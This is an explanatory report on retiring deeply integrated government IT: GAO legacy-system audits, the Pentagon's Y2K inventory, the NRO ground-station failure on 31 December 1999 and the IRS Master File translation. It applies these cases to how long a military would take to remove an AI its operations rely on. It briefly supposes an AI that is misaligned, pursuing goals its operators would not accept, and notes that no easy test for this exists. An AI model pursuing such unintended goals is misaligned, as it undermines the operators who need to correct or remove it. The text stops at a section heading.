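# Decommissioning deeply integrated legacy systems in government and defense, and what it implies for removing a military AI

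## What retiring a government system involves

Decommissioning a computer system means permanently taking it out of service, along with its data, connections, access rights and contracts. Governments often finish this work years late, or abandon it, when many other systems and people depend on the system being removed. That record is relevant to how long a military would take to remove an AI that its command, supply and intelligence work relied on, and to what would stop working in the meantime. The military might need to remove the AI because of a dispute with the supplier, or because the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators did not intend and would not accept. There is little direct evidence about such removals, and the main case is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude AI models in 2026. Far more evidence exists about older software, much of it from government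 auditors who tracked the costs and missed deadlines.

### The basic terms

A legacy system is an old system still in use that is costly or risky to maintain and hard to replace. A 2017 US statute defines it as a system that is outdated or obsolete, according to testimony Walsh (2023) gave to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress (*Information Technology*). Under the UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, revised in August 2026, a system of any age now counts as legacy if its continued use creates a persistent and unacceptable burden or risk, and failing any one of seven tests is enough. One test covers contracts that have lapsed without a suitable replacement, and another covers reliance on another legacy system. A recent AI model could therefore qualify soon after its contract ended, and the systems built on it could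 too.

A mission-critical system is one whose failure would stop an agency from doing a core part of its job. The US State Department's visa software is an example. In June 2015 a hardware failure halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas, according to Walsh. Retiring a system can cause the same kind of stoppage if the agency switches it off before anything else can do its work. The capability gap is the time between switching a system off and restoring the functions it performed, and much of the procedure for retiring a system is meant to keep that gap short.

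### A retirement, step by step

Suppose an agency runs a thirty-year-old payroll program. Every two weeks the program sends a payment file to a bank, a withholding report to the tax office and a contribution record to a pension fund. Each transfer goes through an interface, a connection that passes data or commands from one system to another. The receiving systems are dependents, because they need the payroll program's output. Dependents can also be documents, routines or people. For example, a budget clerk who copies the payroll total into a spreadsheet every month is a dependent that no network diagram will show.

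**Inventory.** The agency begins by finding all of this. In principle, its records should already contain the information. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US federal security standard, lists interfaces, information flows, connected systems, users and access rights among the details an agency can record for each system. Actual records tend to be worse. The UK government's *Managing legacy technology* lists hard-to-trace dependencies and missing documentation among the main technical obstacles to migration, and notes that organisations lose knowledge of older systems over time. The inventory is harder for systems with many connections. Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, draws on 437 systems, and auditors found that the office in charge of it had failed to put several required interface controls in place, MeriTalk reported.

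Once the inventory is done, the agency has four broad options. It can repair the program, for instance by moving it to newer hardware. It can wrap the program, leaving the old code alone and adding new software to handle its exchanges with users and other systems. It can replace the program, or retire it with no successor. Britain's tax authority uses a form of wrapping to let its systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, share data with modern ones. Wrapping is usually quicker than replacement, but the old program stays in use, and the wrapper now depends on it too.

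Keeping the old system can be the sensible choice. The agencies Walsh describes weigh security risk, importance to the mission, cost and performance. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that modernizing some systems would cost more than maintaining them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduced the danger from computers with unsupported operating systems by isolating them or disconnecting them from networks. That helps against remote attackers, though GAO has warned that someone could still get in with a USB stick.

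**Moving the data.** If the agency decides to replace the payroll program, it writes a migration plan. The *Information System Decommissioning Guide* (2011) from the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land for the Interior Department, is a fairly complete model. Staff there must record where and when every category of data will move, and list every interface that will change or disappear. They must also identify any security controls that the old system provides to other systems, a dependence that is easy to overlook. In the payroll case, the agency also needs to move the running totals for the year. If it changes programs in July and moves only current salaries, the annual statement it sends the tax office will cover only half the year.

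**Testing.** The Bureau of Land Management requires a test plan that names the testers, the cases and how the testers will report results. For payroll, the strongest test is parallel running, in which the old and new systems both calculate everyone's pay for a few cycles but only the old one sends money. Staff compare the results and explain each mismatch before relying on the new system. The new system may be wrong, or the old one may have been applying an undocumented rule, in which case the agency has to find out whether the rule is a mistake or a legal requirement.

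**Security approval.** A system also needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on a US government network. A named official takes responsibility for the risk, and a working replacement can go unused until that official signs. The old and new systems may both be live during a migration, so the Bureau's planners have to cover the security of the overlap as well as that of the new system.

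**Cutover** is when work moves from the old system to the new one. A careful agency replacing a payroll system would schedule it just after a payday, to leave as much time as possible before the next one. It would also keep a fallback, which is a working manual or automated alternative it can return to if the new system fails. For payroll, that is the old program, still installed and still able to connect to the bank. The fallback becomes less useful with each pay cycle, because new hires and pay rises go into the new system and the old data falls out of date.

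**Shutdown.** The Bureau of Land Management starts planning the shutdown only after seven officials have signed a certificate that the migration succeeded. They include the owners of the old and new systems and the heads of security, privacy and records. Staff then freeze the final version of the old system and archive enough software, documentation and security settings to restart it if necessary. A further certificate confirms that the system is out of production, and a review records lessons and the location of the archives.

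**Clearing up** means dealing with whatever the old system leaves behind. In the payroll example, the most dangerous leftover is the login that lets the old program send payment instructions to the bank. If nobody cancels it, it still works, and fewer people are watching it. GCSB's *System Decommissioning* (2025), part of the security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, calls for notifying every connected system, transferring or cancelling access rights and licences, changing firewalls and switches, and wiping residual data, including data held in the cloud. GSA, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, starts its checklist with a review of contract expiry and renewal dates and has agencies identify the old system's user accounts. The DoD Office of Inspector General was concerned enough about leftover data to give it a separate audit, *Audit of the DoD's Management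 of Data Remaining After the Retirement* (2025), which covers retired financial systems.

All of these documents describe how a retirement ought to go. GAO's audits give a better idea of how often agencies get that far.

### How much old software there is

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion on IT each year, and agencies typically report that about 80% of it goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's July 2025 audit, *Information Technology*. The Department of Defense alone requested $47.8 billion for unclassified IT in fiscal 2025 (GAO, 2026).

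The 80% figure is easy to misread because it covers every existing system, including modern ones that work well. Private companies also spend most of their IT money on upkeep. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) gives a range of 67–70% for heavily regulated industries, compared with as much as 70–85% at large public bodies such as NHS England. A more direct measure is the share of systems that are legacy, which the UK government estimated at 28% for central departments in 2024. That estimate is also rough. Individual organisations ranged from 10% to 60%, and around 15% of survey respondents could not estimate the extent of their legacy systems.

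For its 2025 audit, GAO asked the 24 major agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act each to name the three legacy systems it most needed to modernize. They named 69 in total. To find the worst of these, GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO withheld the systems' names to avoid helping attackers choose targets.

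The oldest of the 11 systems belongs to the Department of Defense, which had no documented plan for modernizing it, although modernization was reportedly already under way. GAO checks such plans for milestones, a description of the work, and an account of what will happen to the old system. Milestones were complete for five of the 11 systems, the description of the work for four, and the account of the old system's fate for only three.

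In GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), a podcast interview, Walsh warned that an agency without a shutdown plan can end up paying to maintain both the old system and the new one. For example, delays to its student aid program forced the Department of Education to keep one legacy system longer than planned, at an extra cost of at least $26.5 million. GAO has asked Congress to require modernization plans for the systems most in need, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted.

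In a similar exercise in June 2019, GAO had picked ten systems out of 65. They were about 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) identifies the owners of those three as the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. The Defense system on the 2019 list was a 14-year-old maintenance system, not the 60-year-old one on the 2025 list. Of the other seven, the Department of Health and Human Services expected to need another decade, and Homeland Security had no completion date.

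Age seems to have mattered. The three finished systems were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019, and none of the five that were 35 or older was complete by February 2025. Having a full plan at the outset made less difference than GAO's advice suggests. The Interior Department had one in 2019 and was still not done, while the Office of Personnel Management had not shown GAO one by May 2023 but finished anyway. Ten cases are too few to establish how much either age or planning matters.

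### How far the worst cases can be trusted

The success rate of three in ten comes from unusually difficult systems, so it likely understates the normal rate. Agencies chose their own worst systems, and GAO then kept the worst of those. The scoring also gave points for features that make a system slow to replace, such as old age and programming languages that few people can still write.

Some modernization projects have gone more smoothly, according to the agencies that ran them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development received about $13.9 million to modernize a mainframe and five COBOL applications, and ran the project from August 2018 to August 2022 with no reported cost overrun. The Navy told GAO that one consolidation effort had retired at least 11 legacy systems and saved more than $100 million. Savings can be slow to appear, however. The federal fund that paid for the housing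 project had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, and GAO found that 11 of them had so far saved a combined $13.5 million. In a much less successful case, GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system and paused a fourth attempt in 2023.

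An AI in a command network would resemble GAO's worst cases in its importance to the mission and probably in how much depends on it. But it would not be 60 years old or written in a language whose experts have retired, so GAO's list is better treated as the slow end of the range than as a forecast of how long removing the AI would take.

These durations record how long agencies took, not how fast they could have gone. Half of the respondents to the British survey said that money set aside for fixing legacy systems is frequently spent on something else. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service suspended work on replacing its 60-year-old file of individual taxpayers because it had moved staff and money to higher priorities, and its 2030 target lapsed. After more funding became available, officials set a new target of fiscal year 2028. A military that believed its AI was working against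 it would presumably not wait for the next budget to remove it. Extra money would not, however, be enough to uncover dependencies it didn't know about, such as the clerk with the spreadsheet.

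## Finding every system and connection: the Year 2000 repairs

In the late 1990s the US government had to search nearly all its software for the Y2K fault by a date that nobody could postpone. Many programs stored years as two digits and would misread the year 2000. The search was probably the largest inventory of government software that a deadline has ever forced. Auditors followed it closely, so it is good evidence of how hard hidden dependencies are to find. Agencies finished almost all the repairs in time, but they kept most of the old systems. One of the repairs knocked out a spy-satellite ground station on New Year's Eve.

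### The date fault and how programmers repaired it

For decades programmers had saved storage by writing 1997 as 97. In that format 2000 looks the same as 1900, so a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60 instead of 40. Some errors appeared years early, because software also handles future dates. The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies, had a system that used dates to select items for deletion, and it wrongly marked more than 90,000 items before anyone discovered the problem in 1996, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computer Problems Threaten DOD Operations* (1998).

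The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the program, its stored files and any other system that read those files. Windowing was quicker because programmers could leave the stored dates alone and add a rule for choosing the century. With a dividing line at 50, for example, the program would read 66 as 1966 and 10 as 2010. Fisher's *A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* lists one other basic technique, encoding or encapsulation, in which programmers repack or shift dates so that old code can still process them. Agencies had to search their code whichever method they used. Even with windowing, programmers had to find every routine that handled a date, according to *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*.

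Windowing could also make two repaired systems read the same two-digit year differently. Given the year 40, a system that divided at 30 would read 1940, and one that divided at 50 would read 2040. Each repair also stopped working once real dates passed its dividing year. *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that some officials expected agencies to replace the systems before that happened. Don Arnold of Wang Federal Systems, a contractor, objected that people had once made the same assumption about two-digit dates.

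Arnold was right about some systems. In January 2020 parking meters, cash registers and a wrestling video game failed, according to Scoop's *Y2K bug has a 2020 echo*. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* explained that programs with this fault placed the years 20 to 99 in the 1900s, so they read 2020 as 1920. Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) cites a New Scientist estimate that about 80% of all Y2K repairs used windowing. If that is roughly right, the small number of reported failures suggests that owners had replaced or updated most of the affected systems by 2020, or had chosen a later dividing line.

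The Agriculture Department planned for this more carefully than most agencies. Its systems database recorded whether each system had a windowed repair and which years the window covered. Any temporary fix to a system that others depend on needs a record like that, or the people who later take over the system won't know when the fix will stop working.

### Counting the Pentagon's systems

Before Y2K, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology, according to the chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (cited in GAO's *Lessons Learned Can Be Applied to Other Management Challenges*, 2000). The Department of Defense, which had the most to count, estimated that it had 1.5 million computers, 10,000 networks and 28,000 systems.

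The last of those numbers was uncertain because Defense had not settled what counted as a system. In August 1997, the F-16 fighter program reported 86 systems aboard its aircraft and the F-15 program reported 32, while the programs for the C-17 transport and the B-2 bomber each counted everything on board as one system. Some organizations also listed the small programs that downloaded and processed information from their main systems, but the Defense Logistics Agency did not. Those small programs depended on the main systems, and an inventory that leaves them out will make a system look easier to remove than it is. The total was also still growing, as Defense's count of systems that were not mission-critical rose by more than 3,700 between November 1997 and February 1998.

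Defense had a central inventory, a database called the Defense Integration Support Tools, or DIST. Each entry had room for more than 140 details, but many managers entered only the minimum, sometimes just a name. GAO's *Improvements to DOD Systems Inventory Needed for Year 2000 Effort* (1997) describes a Defense analysis of 223 important entries. The analysis found that 55% listed no interfaces with other systems, 77% did not record which computer site ran the system, and 26% did not record which organization was responsible for it. Defense had chosen to keep and build on these systems, so it had more reason to document them than most. The Air Force found over 1,100 systems in DIST that did not appear in its own records. The Army said it did not trust the database and kept using its own.

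The database was also unreliable about which systems had been shut down. In health care, civilian personnel and transportation, it listed 92 legacy systems as shut down by April 1996, but the managers in charge told GAO that only 43 had closed. The other 49 were therefore still running, presumably with working connections and user accounts.

Then, in February 1998, Defense officials classified DIST as secret. They worried, reasonably, that detailed information about every mission-critical system was available on the internet. But system managers could no longer update their entries or check whether the systems they connected to were ready, and officials did not expect a replacement until the middle of summer. A list of system dependencies helps an attacker for the same reasons it helps a repair team. Anyone tracing the connections of an AI on classified networks would face this conflict between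 secrecy and access from the start.

The inventory was weakest on interfaces. In February 1998, with under two years left, half of the 28 Defense components (the services, agencies and offices that make up the department) did not know which of their interfaces were at risk. Seven reported nothing about them. Four, including the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, entered them as "to be determined". Three had listed their interfaces but had not worked out whether the date fault affected them.

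Once an interface was found, the people at both ends had to agree on a date format and when to switch to it. Defense told its components in April 1997 to put these agreements in writing, but gave no guidance on what they should contain. None of the components that GAO reviewed had finished all of theirs. A test in July 1997 had shown what could go wrong. Staff set the clocks forward on the Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. One part of the system failed and began sending error messages to the main computer, which shut down even though it had no date fault of its own.

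Some faults came from organizations the government did not control. By mid-February 2000, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 submitters. Officials traced most of these claims to health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. The claims went back to the senders, and the harm seems to have been small. But a federal agency could have repaired every system it owned and still received them.

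### Why the number of systems fell

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collected progress reports from the 24 largest agencies every quarter.

| Date | Mission-critical systems | Ready for 2000 | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | $3.9 billion |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | $8.05 billion |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | $8.38 billion |

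In November 1997, according to OMB, agencies were still repairing 55% of these systems, replacing 11%, and planning to retire 4%. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (December 1999) reported that only eight were not ready, six at Defense and two at the Justice Department.

The list had also shrunk by 2,414 systems. The 4% that were retired came to only 381 systems, about a sixth of the difference. Reclassification accounts for a good part of the rest, because OMB let each agency decide which of its systems were mission-critical, and several changed their minds. Defense cut its number from 3,135 to 2,642 in a few months of 1998 by reconsidering which functions were critical and which systems those functions needed, according to Route Fifty's *Defense's forecast of 2000 repairs spending is increasing, report says* (1999). The amount of work did not fall with the count. The Army's count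 fell from 528 to 442, while its cost estimate rose from $316 million to $386 million.

In a news story that the Co-Intelligence Institute reposted, one critic worried that agencies were moving systems down a tier so that they would escape attention. Outsiders could not easily check this, and the FBI refused to release a list of the systems it had reclassified. But there was also a legitimate reason to shorten the lists. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had complained that the Defense Department could not tell whether one component's video conferencing system mattered more than another's logistics system. The board thought a proper ranking would cut the number of top-priority systems by a factor of ten or more.

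Reclassification probably did not hide many unrepaired systems either. By December 1999 agencies had finished work on over 97% of their non-mission-critical systems, which would have included any that had been reclassified. The agencies reported this figure themselves, but few serious failures followed in January to contradict it.

The federal cost estimate more than doubled in two years. The June edition of OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) attributes $1.05 billion of the $1.30 billion rise between February and May 1999 to Defense, whose estimate went from $1.9 billion in early 1998 to a final $3.6 billion. GAO had questioned the first figure at the time and warned that Defense could not work out what resources it needed without a complete inventory. The final federal total of $8.38 billion is on the low side because OMB left out replacements agencies would have bought anyway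 and the federal share of repairs to state systems.

### Repair instead of removal

Agencies had to open up almost every system they owned to meet the Year 2000 deadline, and senior officials were demanding results, but the Defense Department still planned to keep most of its old software. Of the 28,586 systems it reported in February 1998, it planned to repair 62%, retire 5% and replace about 2.5%. Most of the rest already worked.

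The deadline probably encouraged this. A repair team had to change only how a program handled dates, but a replacement had to do everything the old program did and be ready by January 1, 2000. Replacements also ran late. One that the Defense Logistics Agency was counting on to help manage its $5 billion-a-year fuel business was already four or five months behind schedule. If a replacement fell too far behind, the agency would have to repair the system it had meant to scrap, with little time left. The agency had no contingency plans for this until GAO raised the matter, because it had assumed that all its systems would be ready.

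Many of the repaired systems stayed in use for decades. At least half of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list were already running in 1999. A military told to make a suspect AI safe by a fixed date would have a similar incentive to patch or restrict it, and might then keep using it long after the deadline.

### The satellite ground station

Experts expected testing to take 45% of the Y2K effort. Testing one program was fairly simple, because staff could set its clock forward and see what happened. Showing that a whole chain of systems would work together was harder. An end-to-end test does this by running a task through every system it needs, from the first input to the final result. Defense chose what to include by tracing the path information followed during each primary mission, a method it called thin line analysis. It reported 31 major end-to-end tests, 36 operational evaluations and 56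 large-scale integration tests.

Most of this work succeeded. The Defense Department had repaired 2,101 mission-critical systems, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre reported one significant failure among them. Myers reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (2000) that computers processing spy satellite signals at a National Reconnaissance Office ground station failed at 7 p.m. in Washington on December 31. That was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the standard that many military systems follow. Controllers never lost command of the satellites, which kept sending data, but the station could not process it.

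Staff had confirmed the problem by about 7:30 p.m. and reported it roughly two hours later. The report then moved slowly, even though the Pentagon had set up a center to watch for this kind of event. At 9:30 p.m. the admiral in charge of Y2K monitoring assured reporters that there had been no glitches, because nobody had told him about the problem. Hamre heard about it at around 10:45.

The cause was the Y2K repair. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on January 13, Defense spokesman Kenneth Bacon compared the station to an artificial lung that doctors cannot stop to test a new part. An end-to-end test would have meant shutting the system down, so officials chose to test the repair in sections. Each section passed, but two were incompatible, and nobody found out until the real date arrived.

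Staff fell back on a manual procedure that Hamre said they had planned and rehearsed. It started at about half of normal capacity and reached roughly 90% over the next two days as staff got better at it. Hamre said automated processing resumed late on Sunday, January 2, while Defense told GAO it resumed on January 3. Hamre credited having the right people on duty that night. An organization that had let its manual skills lapse could not count on having such people.

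The fallback was also not fully separate from the main system. At a Department of Defense briefing on January 4, a reporter asked why staff had not relied on the backup while they tested the repair. Hamre answered that the backup procedure used the same components as the main system. It could work around a fault in how those components fitted together, but presumably not the loss of the components themselves. A military that expected people to take over from an AI would need to check for the same weakness, for instance whether those people get their data through software that the AI also runs.

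### The dispute over what the Pentagon lost

On January 13 the Chicago Tribune reported that the failure had all but blinded US photo reconnaissance satellites for nearly three days. Bacon called the story "one part fact and two parts fiction" and said the interruption had lasted only hours. The paper's Washington bureau chief stood by its sources, according to Deseret News.

The sources disagree partly about what counts as an outage. Hamre first said the complete stoppage lasted two to three hours, and Murray (2000), in *Defense*, says it ran from 7 p.m. to about 10 p.m. Hamre later said the backup was running by 11:45 p.m., which would allow for a stoppage of nearly five hours. The period of reduced capacity lasted much longer, about two days if automated processing came back on Sunday and closer to three, near the Tribune's figure, if it came back on Monday. Murray calls the whole episode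 a three-day outage.

Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the country missed, because the details are classified. Hamre acknowledged that some data "is lost forever", as Aviation Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says* reported, but said the backup had met every high-priority military need. Bacon said that other collection systems overlapped with this one and that early-warning satellites were never affected. When a reporter asked how officials could know that the missing data was unimportant if they had never seen it, Bacon again cited the overlapping systems. That is a fair answer for something like a troop build-up, which several sensors would pick up, but a weaker one for anything that only this system could see. Another reporter said that people who had worked on the problem considered it far more serious than the Pentagon admitted.

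The overlap also weakens the Pentagon's reason for skipping the full test. If other systems could cover for the station on New Year's Eve, they could probably have covered for it during a planned shutdown months earlier. Instead the station failed during a worldwide terrorism alert, on the day Russia's president stepped down. Bacon said officials had expected the repair to work and preferred to keep the system running. When a reporter asked whether a planned outage would have been better, he said he could not answer.

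The public learned of the failure only because Defense had promised to be open about Y2K. Hamre said it was the first time the department had reported on one of these systems. Other repairs or replacements may have disabled intelligence systems without anyone outside hearing about it, so the public record probably makes such work look safer than it is.

### How quickly the government moved

Y2K is the best evidence that a government can change its software quickly when it has to. Large agencies had 21% of their mission-critical systems ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. The Defense Department made its repairs even later and faster. In August 1998 Hamre admitted that the department was not fixing systems quickly enough to meet its own deadlines, according to Route Fifty's *Defense rethinks Y2K strategy* (1998). That month the Secretary of Defense told the department's leaders to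 treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and 16 months later all but six mission-critical systems were ready.

Countries that spent far less also had few failures, so the task may have been easier than it looked, an objection a reporter raised with Hamre on January 1. GAO offers a partial explanation, citing a Senate committee's finding that late starters gained a great deal from fixes and test results that others had shared online. A retrospective in the Gulf Times also argues that the threat was real, noting that 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999. The evidence of a real threat is fairly strong for Defense, whose command system failed a test in 1997 and whose supply system had already marked the wrong items for deletion. Still, some of the money may have gone to fixing faults that would have caused little trouble.

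The quick repairs also followed a slow start and had unusual help. Defense officials issued their first warning in November 1995, but the steering committee in charge of the response did not meet until September 1997. Congress held over 100 hearings in four years and set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money, and one House subcommittee graded each agency's progress. Agencies could rehire retired staff without the usual cut to their pay or pension. Every agency knew the date years ahead and knew what kind of fault to look for.

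A military removing an AI might well have the money and political attention that the Year 2000 repairs had, but it might not have years of warning, particularly if it was removing the AI because of a sudden dispute with the supplier or because it had discovered that the AI was misaligned. Testers could also make a date fault appear by changing a computer's clock, but there is no equally simple test for misalignment.

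Y2K programmers also had a narrower job than anyone replacing a system. If a payroll program contained a rule from 1975 that nobody understood, they could leave it alone as long as the program handled dates correctly.

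## Recovering the rules inside COBOL-era programs

A team replacing that payroll program would have to find out what the 1975 rule did, decide whether the agency still wanted it, and make the new program treat the same people the same way. A large government system can contain thousands of such rules, and the code is often the only complete record of them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began its current attempt to replace one of these systems in 2009 and had spent $2 billion by September 2024, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Much of the original system was still running in 2026.

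### What the old programs do

Most of these programs repeat a fairly simple job many times. They read a file of accounts, apply the latest transactions, work out what each person owes or should receive, and pass the results to other systems. Many are in COBOL, which uses English-like statements suited to business records. Others are in assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's instructions, so a single tax rule can take pages of code.

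The IRS's 60-year-old file of individual taxpayers, the Individual Master File, uses both languages. According to an IRS privacy assessment, transactions build up during the day and an IBM mainframe processes them at night. The run produces refund data, notices to taxpayers and files for other systems. Virtually every IRS application depends on that output, directly or indirectly.

Old programs like this one can be very reliable. The Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* puts the availability of the agency's computing services, including mainframes, at 99.99% or better, or less than an hour of downtime a year. GAO's 2025 list of critical legacy systems includes two Treasury systems that run on COBOL and assembly, and vendors still support the hardware and software of both.

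Decades of changes, rather than age alone, make these programs hard to replace. A program that had done exactly the same thing since 1965 might be fairly easy to copy, but Congress keeps changing the tax code. Each change can leave behind a new credit, exceptions to it, a transition rule for people who filed under the old law, and a later correction. The code keeps applying these rules after the programmers retire and the memos are lost. When the IRS (2024) assessed the privacy risks of the new software meant to take over the file's core work, it recorded that the system had no data dictionary, the document that defines what each field means.

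Few people can fill in those gaps from memory. Assembly programmers can take years to become proficient, according to the inspector general's findings reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says*. According to the Treasury plan, new IRS staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. Walsh told Congress that the Social Security Administration has had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL.

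### From old code to new

The first step is to extract the rules from the code, which the IRS calls logic harvesting. Programmers trace each result back through the code to the inputs that produced it and write down the rule in plain language. Tax or benefits specialists then compare the rule with the law. Sometimes they find a rule that has no basis in law, or a law that the code applies in an unexpected way.

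The team then has to choose between translating the program and rewriting it. A translation reproduces the old program's behavior, including its mistakes, piece by piece in a modern language. A rewrite starts from the recovered rules and usually produces a cleaner program, but it will lack any rule the team failed to find.

The IRS mostly translated the two core programs of the Master File instead of redesigning them. The old design needed two programs because each could hold only one part of a taxpayer's account in memory at a time. The new Java versions can hold the whole account, so one program could do the work of both. The IRS still kept them separate and left the merger for later, which probably made the results easier to compare.

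The data can also cause problems, because records that staff entered over several decades may use the same field in different ways or contain codes that nobody has used since the 1980s. The old program handles these records because programmers added a workaround each time something broke, but the new one may reject or misread them.

Finally, the agency compares the old and new programs' results. The IRS sorted its mismatches into three groups, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Some were coding errors in the new Java code. Others came from faults in the old system's logic or data, including inconsistent formats that had never caused trouble in daily use. The team left the remaining differences in place after testing confirmed that they did not harm other systems.

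The new program has to match the old one's results and finish on time. In October 2023 the IRS engine took 4.6 hours for a run with a three-hour limit. It met the limit after engineers increased the number of mainframe partitions it used from two to four.

### How a good translation can pay people wrongly

In a hypothetical pension office, an old COBOL program raises every pension each January by the rate of inflation, in this case 3.1%. The increase takes one retiree's monthly pension from $1,000.25 to $1,031.25775. The program stores the result in a field with two decimal places. COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer specifies rounding, so the new pension is $1,031.25. The team translating the program into Java uses a function that rounds to the nearest cent, and gets $1,031.26.

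The extra penny matters because a later routine pays a $40 heating supplement to anyone whose pension is $1,031.25 or less. The old program pays this retiree $1,071.25 a month and the new one pays $1,031.26. Both versions apply the right increase and the same supplement rule, so a reviewer reading them side by side could easily approve the translation.

The old program also has a line that adds $85 a month for people who retired from office 47 before 1983. No comment or manual explains it. The translators assume it is leftover test code and remove it. Their test cases are all recent retirees, so every test passes. Then the office runs both programs on its full file and finds that the new one calculates payments $85 a month too low for 212 people.

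The mismatch shows the team where to look but not which program is right. The $85 might come from a court settlement, in which case omitting it would break the law. It might also be a temporary payment that should have ended in 1990, in which case the old program has been overpaying people for decades and a perfect translation would continue to do so. The team would need the legal file to find out, and nobody may have kept it. Similarly, the missing penny is the old program's error if pension law requires rounding to the nearest cent.

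The IRS judged success by whether the new outputs matched the old ones. That is a sensible test of a translation, but a new engine could pass it and still repeat any errors the Master File already produced.

### Replacing the Individual Master File

The IRS abandoned its first replacement, the Customer Account Data Engine, in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. It started a second, CADE 2, the same year. One major milestone, replacing selected functions, then slipped from 2014 to 2023. Members of Congress could easily have missed this delay because the IRS's quarterly reports left out the original goals. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Planning and Improve Reporting for Its Modernization Programs* (2024) points out that the program stayed within its schedule estimates for 2019 and 2020 even as it fell nine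 years behind.

| Goal | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replace selected functions | 2014 | Slipped to 2023; the IRS later split the work into separate projects |
| Replace the whole file | 2030 | Lapsed when the IRS suspended key projects |
| Launch the new core engine | January 2025 | In regular use since mid-2025 |
| Replace the whole file | Fiscal year 2028 | Unfinished; the IRS paused its modernization programs in March 2025 |

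The work also depended on very few people. Terry Milholland, the former IRS chief technology officer, told Federal News Network that the agency was just starting to convert its assembly code to Java when an engineer named Wang left. In *2018 could be the year the IRS crosses the final frontier*, he expressed frustration at seeing what was possible but not happening.

In April 2016 the IRS set up a project to convert just two programs, the most complex in the file. They post transactions to accounts, settle the balances, and determine whether to issue a refund or send a notice. The team was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running the new versions alongside the live system. By September 2023 it knew it would miss this goal. The chief information officer let parallel running begin in April 2024 anyway, while programmers kept fixing defects.

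An IRS briefing warned that, under this plan, the new engine would go live in January 2025 without ever having run in production during a peak filing season. The team would not have fully tested the end-of-year cycles, and it might have to fix defects in them months after launch. Staff would also have to keep the old system ready as a fallback. TIGTA found that the IRS had nevertheless marked the schedule risk as closed in its report to Congress.

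The IRS then decided to wait until after the 2025 filing season. It estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, a figure that TIGTA cited and Government Executive reported in *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). That is about 0.01% of the refunds the IRS pays in a year, so the delay was probably worth the money.

Politics then disrupted the wider program. In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernization work to reconsider its priorities, and by June it had drafted nine initiatives to replace its 23 programs. Sam Corcos, a startup executive reviewing the work for the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), announced about $1.5 billion in cuts. He said the contracts had been adding complexity, Lawder reported for Reuters. The IRS also lost many of the people who might have explained the old code. Between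 January 2025 and January 2026, 29% of its IT staff left and it reassigned another 13%, according to FedScoop.

The new engine went into production despite all this, and both programs have run consistently since mid-2025, according to the Treasury plan. The IRS has also converted several of the runs that prepare transactions for posting. Converting the two core programs took about nine years. The rest of the file may go faster, because the IRS started with the hardest part and now has a tested method.

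It is unclear when the IRS will finish. The agency acknowledged in April 2026 that more work remained, according to Government Executive (2026). In June, GAO was still waiting for details of the new modernization framework. Under the Treasury plan, programmers are to keep translating assembly code through fiscal year 2027. By October the head of the IRS was promoting an "AI-first IRS". *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had barely changed since it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

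Even the cost of this kind of work is hard to predict. In 2024, the IRS estimated that it would cost $549 million for the Business Master File, the equivalent system for companies. An independent assessment the same year, which assumed a larger and more complex job, estimated $1.25 billion.

### Social Security's plan to finish in months

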